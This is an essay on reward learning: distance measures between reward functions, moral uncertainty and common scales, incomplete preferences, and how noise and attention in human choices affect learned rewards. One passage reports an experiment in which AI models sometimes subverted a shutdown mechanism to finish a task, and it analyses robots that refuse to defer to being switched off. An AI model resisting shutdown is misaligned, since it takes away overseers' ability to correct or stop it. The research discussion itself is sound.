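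The lotteries let a ranking test relative magnitudes. In the driving example, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing and otherwise certain success is then worth 4, which is better than staying parked. Suppose the person also prefers the risky trip to staying parked, but the reward function sets the crash at −100. The risky trip is then worth −1, so one of the six pairs reverses and the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.67. Ranking only the three certain outcomes would have missed the error. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to the coefficient picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often.

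Kaufmann and colleagues devised a measure for reward models trained on text to accompany their work on response times. It correlates the absolute gaps between responses' true scores with the absolute gaps between their learned scores. If three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 5 and a model gives them 0, 4 and 5, the ranking is perfect but the correlation between gaps is −0.04. Scores of 0, 10 and 50 would give a correlation of 1, but so would 0, −10 and −50, which reverse the ranking. Absolute gaps ignore direction, so the measure has to accompany a check of the ranking.

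Researchers still used these tools in 2026. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training method reduced the EPIC distance between image-based reward models and the true reward in every environment tested. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead, because finding the best policy was intractable in its environments.

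*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains simulated robots on them and revises the code. Later revisions helped less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted the coefficients of weighted sums, and the paper offers an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence. It also reports faults in the reference rewards, which no distance from those rewards could reveal. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped backwards scored about as well, so a learned reward at distance zero from that reference would have encouraged the same hopping.

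### The multiplier between candidates

A reward function and the same function times 1,000 are at distance zero under EPIC, STARC and SRRD. This suits a developer who wants to know whether two hypotheses imply the same behaviour. If all the candidates are at STARC distance zero from each other, every positive weighting of them ranks policies the same way, so the multipliers do not matter. If the distances are small but not zero, soundness limits how much of the correct candidate's range the developer could lose by following another. Gleave and colleagues suggest using distance to group reward models trained by different methods, and putting more trust in the larger groups.

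The distances don't help in deciding how to weigh candidate reward functions that disagree. The function that rewards bluntness and the one that rewards tact are as far apart as two functions can be, and multiplying $R_2$ by 10 doesn't change that distance, even though it made the assistant switch its answer.

Some comparisons keep the scale. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures by strictness. The weakest depends only on whether the estimated reward leads to good actions. A stricter one compares the behaviour of two Boltzmann-rational agents, which make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. This measure separates $R_2$ from $10R_2$ because the two imply different rates of mistakes, but only if $\beta$ is fixed in advance.

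The standardised functions from the middle of the STARC calculation all have size 1, but adding them together gives a result that depends on the norm used to measure size, and the theorems hold for any norm. Dividing by the attainable range is the min–max rule, while dividing by Euclidean length is closer to the variance rule, and those two rules can pick different policies from the same credences. The choice of norm hardly matters for a regret bound, because it changes the distance only by a constant factor, but a constant factor on one candidate can decide the outcome of a credence-weighted sum.

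## The view that no common scale exists or is needed

Normalisation rules set, by convention, the multiplier that puts candidate reward functions on a common scale, while distance measures such as STARC leave it out. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that for some kinds of uncertainty no multiplier is correct. If so, the result of averaging the candidates depends on an arbitrary choice of multiplier, and developers have a reason to look for decision rules that don't compare magnitudes.

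### Two elephants and one human

Suppose two elephants and a human are about to suffer temporary pain, and we can spare either the human or both elephants. Suppose also that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure Tomasik took from an outdated estimate and keeps for the sake of the example. We give 50% credence to the view that every individual's pain counts equally and 50% to the view that pain counts in proportion to the number of neurons.

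| Unit | Option | All count equally | Count by neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the human = 1 | Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Two elephants | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Helping both elephants = 1 | Human | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| | Two elephants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We should help the elephants if we measure in human units, but the human if we measure in elephant units. The bottom half of the table describes the same two views as the top half, but every value under the equal view is halved and every value under the neuron view is doubled, so the neuron view gets four times as much relative weight.

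The choice of unit can affect whether a life is judged good. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies young of cancer. On one view, Jim's happiness was worth 10 and his suffering −1. On another, his suffering outweighed his happiness by ten to one. If his happiness has the same value on both views, the values on the second are 10 and −100, and the average value of his life, with equal credence in each view, is −40.5. If his suffering has the same value on both views, the values on the second are 0.1 and −1, and the average is +4.05.

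### Why the puzzle about money has a solution

Tomasik's case resembles an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and may switch before opening it. The other envelope is equally likely to hold twice as much as yours or half as much, so it seems to hold 1.25 times as much on average. But the same argument would then justify switching back.

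The ratio of the amount in the other envelope to the amount in yours does average 1.25, but using your own amount as the unit is a mistake because it is larger in exactly the cases where switching loses. If the envelopes hold \$10 and \$20, switching either gains \$10 or loses \$10, and each envelope is worth \$15 on average. Ackermans (2025) proves in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* that averaging ratios is safe when the unit has the same expected value in every case that the average distinguishes. The total in both envelopes meets this condition. Each envelope holds one third or two thirds of the total, which averages to one half, so there is no reason to switch.

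By this test, human units are safe only if helping the human is worth the same under both moral views. We could check the envelopes because dollars measure their contents independently of the ratio. Tomasik claims that two moral views have no such independent measure.

He accepts that a single utility function provides a common scale. Suppose value is the rate at which neurons fire in certain pleasure centres. We have measured a happy human at 1, and we think two happy elephants are equally likely to total 0.5 or 2. The elephants are then worth 1.25 on average, more than the human. Switching to elephant units doesn't reverse this result, because we know the human's value and are uncertain only about the elephants'.

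### Fixing the unit from one's own experience

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates how much animals of various species can suffer or enjoy by averaging over several theories. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, defends these estimates against Tomasik's argument. The theories all share the view that what matters is pleasure and pain, and differ only about what counts as evidence of an animal's capacity for them. One uses neuron count, for instance, and another uses behaviour. A human's capacity stays at 1 under every theory, because people know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts, and new evidence about chickens would not change that.

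Michael St. Jules similarly argues that people know suffering from their own case and then ask how much of it other animals have. He compares the answer to the discovery that ice is water, so the world contains more water than we thought. On this account, the top half of the elephant table is right and we should help the elephants, provided that neuron count is evidence about pain rather than what matters in itself.

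Commenters on Shiller's essay object that an alien could reason the same way. Suppose a human thinks an alien is equally likely to have half or twice a human's capacity for suffering, and the alien thinks the same about the human. On average, each values the other at 1.25 times itself, so each should rescue the other first. Shiller replies that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience.

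Another commenter imagines a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person has no reason to favour humans or aliens, and would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. Once they experience human life again, they will pay two pennies to help the alien instead, whatever human life turns out to be like, so they are certain to lose a penny. Shiller answers, as with the envelope puzzle, that the person should start with probabilities for how intense each kind of experience is. If one kind has intensity 1 and the other 2, then finding that human experience is a 2 shows that the alien's is a 1, and the odds are no longer even. The commenter doubts that anyone can assign such probabilities, because they presuppose a common unit of intensity.

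St. Jules also grants that human experience supplies more than one unit. Someone may be unsure whether a pain matters half as much or twice as much as a considered wish. Whichever they use as the unit, the other is 1.25 times as important on average. For such cases, he suggests finding the answer separately in each unit and then settling the conflict with a rule that needs no common scale.

### Facts about a person and disagreements about value

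Tomasik's problem can arise in reward learning even though what a user wants is a matter of fact. Tomasik quotes an example from AlexMennen (2013) in which the better option for a single person depends on the scale used. The example applies to the traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The traveller's preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times as strong as the preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam. An assistant can book either Bangkok or a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of Amsterdam.

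| Gap held fixed at 1 | Bangkok | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Cardiff over Amsterdam | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 |

The traveller could reveal the true ratio by answering a question about gambles. Until then, the best choice depends on whether a ratio of 10 would mean that Cardiff is better than expected or that Bangkok is worse. Shiller describes the same difficulty with two charities. If we thought one did five times as much good as the other, and then learn that it does ten times as much, we still don't know which estimate to change.

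Whether the assistant's question has a correct answer depends on what the reward represents. If it represents how much the traveller would enjoy each city, the question has a correct answer, and evidence other than choices might reveal it. If it only summarises the traveller's choices between gambles, there is nothing further to discover, and the same problem arises even though all the uncertainty is about one person.

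Disagreements between value systems are harder still. Suppose one candidate reward function forbids all lies and another permits a lie that spares someone's feelings. The developer can ask the user which rule they accept, but no fact about the user will settle which rule is right, or show how the badness of a lie under one rule compares with the badness of hurt feelings under the other. The developer can use the same two reward functions, fitted to the same data, to represent either question.

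Shiller thinks that some value systems still share a unit. Suppose that in one system only pleasure has value, and in another pleasure has value for the same reasons but autonomy also has value. He treats pleasure as equally valuable in both systems and works out the value of autonomy from how much pleasure it would be worth giving up for it in the second.

A developer could try this with the assistant that is unsure whether its user values bluntness ($R_1$, credence 0.6) or tact ($R_2$, credence 0.4). Suppose correcting a factual error is worth 1 point under both, a blunt tone is worth 0.5 under $R_1$, and a tactful tone is worth 2 under $R_2$. Weighted by credence, bluntness is worth 0.3 and tact 0.8. But suppose saving the user a minute is also worth 1 point under $R_1$ and 4 under $R_2$. If the developer equates the value of a saved minute instead of a corrected error, every value under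 $R_2$ is divided by four, and tact is worth only 0.2, less than bluntness. Shared values fix the scale only when the ratios between them are the same under each candidate, or when the developer has a reason to trust one shared value over the others.

### Options that cannot be ranked

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's values often don't work like this. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. If they did, adding \$100 to one option would settle the choice, but here it would not. Such preferences are incomplete, and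 more data can't reveal an exchange rate between freedom and security for someone who has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that have found incomplete preferences in real people.

The usual argument against incomplete preferences is that people who have them can be exploited. Suppose a person cannot rank B against either A or A minus a dollar. They might swap A for B, then B for A minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This rule prevents the loss, but it makes the right choice depend on what the person gave up earlier, which some decision theorists consider irrational.

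Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such values with several rewards side by side, or with an interval instead of a number. An option worth 3 to 6 cannot be ranked against one worth 4 to 5, but it ranks above one worth 1 to 2. They accept that people are often willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, so a single reward function can work there.

Annotators usually have to pick a winner even when they cannot rank the two responses. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what the answers then look like. They model a person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, adds them together with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be A's lead over B under each utility, $t$ the average weight on the first, and $\tau$ the standard deviation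 of that weight. Then

$$P(A\text{ over }B)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A perfectly rational person therefore looks unreliable wherever their values conflict.

This is a problem for the view that choice noise supplies the scale. Suppose A leads by 3 on accuracy and trails by 1 on kindness, with $t=0.5$ and $\tau=0.25$. The person picks A 84% of the time. If A instead leads by 30 and trails by 10, the probability is still 84%, because the factor of 10 cancels, so this kind of noise contains no information about the overall size of the reward.

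Forced choices can also affect whether an AI system accepts oversight. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. Deferring is never worse if the person chooses rationally. But if the person appears to make mistakes and the robot is certain about what they want, the robot never defers. Letting people say they cannot compare two options removes this false appearance of error. However, the robot can then rank its actions only when one dominates another, and otherwise it remains undecided and does nothing.

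### Values that no amount of another can outweigh

Ordinary reward functions are Archimedean, which means enough copies of any gain, however small, outweigh any fixed loss. Benavoli and colleagues argue that no number of small gains should outweigh disobeying a shutdown instruction. They cite an experiment in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

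A developer could add a bonus for obeying. If each task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 25 is enough when two tasks remain, but a robot with three tasks left could gain 30 by disobeying. With an infinite bonus, an obedient robot would have no reason to do its task well, since $\infty+3$ and $\infty+8$ are both infinite.

The proposed solution is a lexicographic order, in which the robot first compares actions by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Multiplying the values at either level by 10 doesn't change which action the robot chooses. The order still involves a comparison between the two levels, though, because it makes obedience infinitely more important than the task.

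The method depends on ties at the first level. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. But uncertainty can prevent ties here too. If one plan has a 99.9999% chance of leaving the off switch working and another has a 99.9998% chance, the robot must choose the first plan, no matter how much better the second is at the task.

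### Acting only where the candidates agree

A developer can also keep ordinary reward functions and let the system act only when one option is best under every candidate. Multiplying $R_2$ by 10 does not change the result, but the rule often gives no answer. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the equivalent problem for groups of people. If no comparisons between people are possible, all outcomes that cannot be improved for one person without harming another are equally desirable. For the assistant, these outcomes include both the blunt answer and the tactful one.

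Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of candidates grows. Ten candidates that ranked two options independently and at random would all agree in only 1 case in 512, although candidates fitted to the same data will agree far more often. The rule ignores credence as well, so a candidate with a 0.1% chance of being right can block an action. When the candidates disagree, the system can ask the user or do nothing, but doing nothing may be a terrible choice under some of the candidates.

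Rough comparisons can fill some of the gaps. Pivato proposes a compromise between exact comparisons and none, and Amartya Sen had earlier suggested weights that could lie anywhere within some range. In the original assistant example, the blunt answer is better whenever the multiplier on $R_2$ is below 1.5. A developer who is confident that the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 1.2 can therefore choose the blunt answer without knowing the exact value. If the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, the range doesn't settle which answer is better.

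### Worst-case rules

Another cautious rule is to pick the option whose lowest reward under any candidate is highest. This rule needs no credences, but it does need a common scale, because finding an option's lowest reward requires comparing a number from $R_1$ with a number from $R_2$.

| Option | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Lowest | Lowest with $R_2$ multiplied by 10 | Lowest with 4 added to $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
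| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

B wins with the original numbers, and A wins after either change. In a weighted sum, a larger multiplier gives a candidate more influence. Under the worst-case rule, it gives $R_2$ less influence here, because $R_2$'s rewards are no longer the lowest. Adding a constant also changes the worst-case result, though it would never change the result of a weighted sum. So the worst-case rule, unlike the sum, also requires knowing the constant, which comparisons of responses to the same prompt do not reveal.

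A variant picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one under a given candidate. Adding a constant to a candidate does not affect this choice, but multiplying one by a positive number can. With the original numbers, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks A. If $R_2$ is multiplied by 10, the largest regret rises to 10 for A and stays at 2 for B, so the rule picks B.

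### Voting and bargaining

Rules that use only each candidate's ranking of the options avoid a common scale. The simplest is to follow the candidate with the highest credence. One objection is that this ignores the stakes. A system with 51% credence in a candidate that slightly favours better spelling would accept a 49% chance of giving a dangerous medical answer. Defenders reply that calling the stakes higher under one candidate already assumes a common scale. The reply is consistent, but few developers would accept it in a case like this.

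The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the candidates. If the 0.6 credence in bluntness splits into 0.35 for bluntness with jokes and 0.25 for bluntness without, tact has the highest credence, at 0.4. A vote weighted by credence avoids this, since both versions of bluntness support the blunt answer, but it still ignores the stakes and can produce cycles.

Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions represent the different views, bargain and divide resources. This suits a donor, who can split money between charities. An assistant cannot split a single answer, but the factions could trade across many answers, as in Nash voting, where each has a limited budget of votes.

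John Nash's bargaining rule is also independent of units. It picks the option with the largest product of gains over what would happen if negotiations failed. Suppose failure is worth 0 under both candidates in the table above. The products are 5 for A and 6 for B, and multiplying $R_2$ by 10 makes them 50 and 60, so B wins either way. But if failure is worth 2 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$, the products are 3 and 2, and A wins. No real negotiation takes place between hypotheses, so the developer has to stipulate what failure would mean.

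A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows what developers give up by using such rules. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI system that serves many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose that the system and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility, that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that everyone agrees about at least one pair. The system must then maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine which weights are correct. The same algebra applies to candidate reward functions, so a developer who refuses to choose multipliers will build a system that either behaves as if it had them or violates one of the conditions.

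The worst-case rule violates the axioms of expected utility. If option A is worth 1 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$, and option B is worth 0 under $R_1$ and 1 under $R_2$, the rule scores each option at its lowest reward, 0. A fair coin flip between them is worth 0.5 under both candidates, so the rule ranks the coin flip above either option. Someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its outcomes.

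A commenter on the post about Harsanyi's theorem describes a case where preferring a coin flip to either certain outcome looks fair. One agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. A coin flip gives each a 50% chance, while either certain outcome leaves one of them with nothing. The coin flip is a reasonable compromise because both agents exist and could fight. With two hypotheses about a single user, nobody gains from the compromise, and the assistant still has a 50% chance of giving the answer the user doesn't want.

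## Whether choice noise tracks how much people care

The four views on where a common scale could come from first disagree about whether people make fewer mistakes when they care more about the result. If noise in people's choices supplies the scale, the log-odds of choosing an improvement must be proportional to how much it is worth to the person. Suppose a person's choices between gambles show that one improvement is worth three times as much to them as another. If they pick the smaller improvement 73% of the time, they should pick the larger one 95% of the time, because the log-odds should also be three times as large. The person's $\beta$ cancels out of the ratio of the log-odds, so a researcher can run this test without knowing it.

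Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the noise in real choices tracks how much people care, because annotators reject an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost equally often. Small differences between rates near 100% can reflect large differences in reward, but not one as large as the 500-fold difference in their example. If people reject the misspelled answer 99% of the time, the spelling gap is 4.6 points and the medical gap should be about 2,300. With a gap that large, people would almost never pick the dangerous answer, yet slips of the mouse alone would make them pick it far more often.

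Medical errors can also be hard to spot. Suppose 40% of annotators know enough to reject the dangerous answer every time, and the rest pick at random. The dangerous answer then loses 70% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.85 points. Judged by these gaps, the spelling mistake would matter more than five times as much as the medical error.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A scale based on noise also depends on what people are comparing. Most methods assume that people judging fragments of behaviour with several steps compare the sum of the rewards in each fragment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gave an early argument against this. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first fragment has the higher summed reward,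 because the scrape lowers the reward of the second and the crash lies outside the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Their alternative is that people compare regret, which here means the return that a fragment gives up compared with acting optimally from its starting state. If $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$, and chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{summed reward}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

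Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step, and the best return from its current position is 40. Three steps towards the destination lose 3 points and raise the best remaining return to 43, so the regret is 0. Three steps away also lose 3 points but lower the best remaining return to 37, so the regret is 6. If people compare regret with $\beta=1$, they prefer the steps towards the destination 99.8% of the time. A learner that assumes they compare summed reward will infer that those steps earned 6 points more than the steps away, although both lost 3. The inferred 6 points reflect the difference in how good the decisions were. If the destination later moves, a van trained on them as rewards may still head for the old one.

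Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught people the rewards as dollar amounts, including $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and then asked which of two fragments each person preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. For each model, they used the multiplier that best predicted the choices.

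| Model | Average loss on held-out choices | Roughly equivalent probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits people's choices better than summed reward does. In a further test, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the fragment that left the van better placed. But neither model predicts individual choices well, even though the researchers had set the stakes and checked that people understood them. Some pairs may have been near ties, which no model could predict, so the modest fit is not strong evidence that people ignore stakes. The comparison does show that a multiplier fitted to summed reward would have scaled the wrong quantity.

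The regret model also requires less information to come from noise in people's choices. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. People who compare outcomes without error rank winning above safety and safety above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the risk would no longer be worth taking, so only their mistakes could distinguish the two cases. People who judge decisions, as the regret model assumes, would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whatever the outcome. Their error-free choices therefore identify the best policy but not the multiplier.

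Regret and summed reward predict the same choices for a chatbot that receives one reward per response, so this objection applies mainly to agents that act over many steps.

### Differences that are easy to miss

Annotators may choose almost at random because two answers are nearly equal, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases with one equation. If $p$ is the probability of picking the first answer and $\Delta$ is its lead in reward, as the person would judge it after full consideration, then

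$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is now specific to each pair and measures how much attention people give the relevant difference. The model draws on an economic theory in which each bit of information takes effort to process, and $\beta$ falls as that effort rises. The term $\eta$ covers habits unrelated to the content, such as picking whichever answer comes first.

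Xing proves that a single reward function can reproduce the choices if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. For three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. This extends the earlier additivity check to cycles of any length.

Suppose A, B and C are answers to a medical question, worth 2, 1 and 0. B recommends a slightly wrong dose. C is B without its safety warning, so anyone comparing the two notices the omission. A is correct but worded differently, so comparing it with either of the others takes careful reading. The numbers in the table come from an example by Xing, and the last column gives the best Bradley–Terry fit when all three pairs are equally common.

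| Pair | True gap | $\beta$ | Log-odds | Choice rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |

Around the cycle, the log-odds sum to $0.4+2.0-0.4=2.0$, so no reward function fits them exactly. The closest one ranks B above A, even though most people prefer the better answer in every pair, because B's wide margin over C raises B's fitted reward and A's narrow margin over C lowers A's. If $\beta$ were 0.4 for all three pairs, the log-odds would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and their sum around the cycle would be zero. The fit would then return rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so uniform inattention only rescales the rewards.

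Data can also pass the cycle test when annotators are biased. If they consistently favour confident wording, each answer gets a fixed bonus for it, and these bonuses cancel around every cycle. The fitted reward then includes the bonus, even if no one would endorse it on reflection.

Uneven attention makes the scale of the rewards much harder to recover. If a person has the same $\beta$ for every pair, their choices leave only a single multiplier undetermined. If each pair has its own $\beta$, the same choices fit rewards of 2 for A and 1 and 0 for the other two answers, but they also fit a reward of 200 for A if we assume less attention to the pairs that include it. However many choices of this kind we collect, they determine only the order of the compared answers, and even that requires assuming that $\eta$ is zero.

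When people are less attentive, it takes more answers to learn even which option is better. If $\beta\Delta$ is 1, it takes at least 4 answers to identify the better option with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention falls by a factor of ten, so that $\beta\Delta$ is 0.1, the minimum rises to 325.

### Votes on chatbots and judgements of angles

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each chatbot as one option. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, weighted by how often each pair appeared. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

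This is fairly good evidence that no single score per chatbot fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small and uneven attention may not be the cause. The votes mix many prompts and voters, and mixing can create cycles even if every individual follows the Bradley–Terry model. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but this was not statistically significant. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result, raising its probability under noise alone to 6%.

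In a second dataset, from an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the gap between the options was known. Their combined choices followed the logistic curve, with fewer mistakes for larger gaps, but the steepness of the curve varied sixfold between people. For the same one-step gap, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

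The task tests perception, so the gap measures how visible a difference is, not how much anyone values it. A regular relation between gaps and mistakes therefore isn't evidence that the mistakes measure importance. An extra second looking at one bar was also associated with a rise in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the effect of a full step in the angle, though people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

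### What a poor fit recovers

When people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training recovers the closest Bradley–Terry scores. Pukdee and colleagues checked their proof of this with two sets of simulated choices among 16 items. One set followed the model, and they distorted the other so that it no longer fit the model but still had the same closest Bradley–Terry scores.

| With 131,072 comparisons | Choices that fit | Choices that do not fit |
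|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the learned scores, measured from the closest Bradley–Terry scores | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average error in predicted choice rates | 2.8 percentage points | 6.6 percentage points |

The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone that they misdescribe people's choices in one case. The error in the choice rates reveals the problem, but measuring that error requires several judgements of the same pair, which most preference datasets lack.

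Pukdee and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that developers can check for without repeated judgements. If someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are not independent, so the model is suspect. Answers B and C in the medical example are such a pair.

Their experiments on real preference data give another reason for caution about magnitudes. They trained reward models on four datasets, and the average gap between responses ranged from 8.8 to 11.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even an 8.8-point gap would mean that people choose the better response 99.98% of the time. Yet the reward models agreed with the test labels, which came from a stronger reward model, on only 74% to 82% of pairs. Gaps this large probably reflect the fitting procedure more than how consistently people chose.

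### A different β for each comparison

If reliability varies between comparisons, a developer can try to estimate it for each one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a language model that judges whether a person's choice reflects a known bias. In one famous case, people read about a former activist named Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. If the judge gives probability $D$ that a choice reflects bias, the method sets

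$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $\theta=0.5$ and $k=10$, a choice with $D=0.8$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.05, and one with $D=0.2$ gets 0.95. Three suspect choices then have less influence on the scores than one sound choice.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train a language model. This raised the language model's accuracy on test questions from 42.4% to 67.6%. Training with a fixed $\beta$ lowered accuracy to about 1.7%, and no fixed value from 0.1 to 1 did noticeably better. This is expected because a fixed $\beta$ mostly rescales the rewards, so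 the biased answers, which the annotators chose more often, still get higher rewards.

The method's gain over fixed-$\beta$ training depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The gain was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four on which the judge was close to guessing.

These results show that unequal weights can correct the direction of a learned preference, at least with simulated annotators. They give weaker support for using noise as a scale, because this $\beta$ depends on which answer the person picked and so does not describe how people choose. If the correct answer leads by 2 points, the formula gives it an 87% chance of being chosen when that choice looks sound, and gives the biased answer a 48% chance when that choice looks suspect, which adds up to 135% rather than 100%. The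 method is better understood as a way to discount some answers, and the sizes of the rewards then depend partly on the judge's assessments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in using a language model to decide which of people's stated preferences to trust.

### Bringing people closer to the model

Defenders of the noise-based scale can answer that a bad fit is a reason to improve the choice model. Using regret is one improvement, and adding response times is another. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times in their simulations, the benefit of their method disappeared, so the gain came from the times themselves.

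Developers can also change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using grid games like the delivery task. They showed people each fragment's summed reward or regret, trained them to calculate one of these quantities, or reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to compare summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to compare regret.

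| Intervention | Target | People in the treated group | Choices significantly closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
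| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | No | Yes |

Displaying the quantity works only when the developer already knows the reward, so training and rewording are the practical options, but their effects are less dependable. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then played another reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices fit the regret model no better. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes moved choices significantly towards regret instead.

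The interventions mostly changed which quantity people compared. The noise-based scale also requires mistakes to become rarer at the right rate as the difference in that quantity grows. Better training could make this harder to observe, because a person who calculates both totals correctly will pick the higher one whether it leads by 1 point or by 50. The results are also a problem for the defenders, because if the wording of a question can change how often people choose each option, those frequencies partly measure the wording.

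### Varying stakes and visibility separately

None of these studies varied how much a difference mattered independently of how easy it was to see. An experiment that did so could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would first use choices between gambles to find two flaws in chatbot answers, one that matters three times as much to participants as the other. They would then show each flawed answer beside a corrected one, either as plain text or with the changed passage highlighted and explained. Highlighting makes a flaw easier to notice without changing how much it matters. Many people would judge each pair, so the choice rates could be measured directly instead of taken from a reward model's smoothed estimates.

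The table shows how often people would pick the corrected answer under three hypotheses. Under the last hypothesis, $\beta$ is 1 with highlighting and 1/3 without it.

| Flaw | Noise follows importance | Noise follows visibility | Noise follows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, plain text | 73% | 73% | 58% |
| Minor, highlighted | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Major, plain text | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| Major, highlighted | 95% | 95% | 95% |

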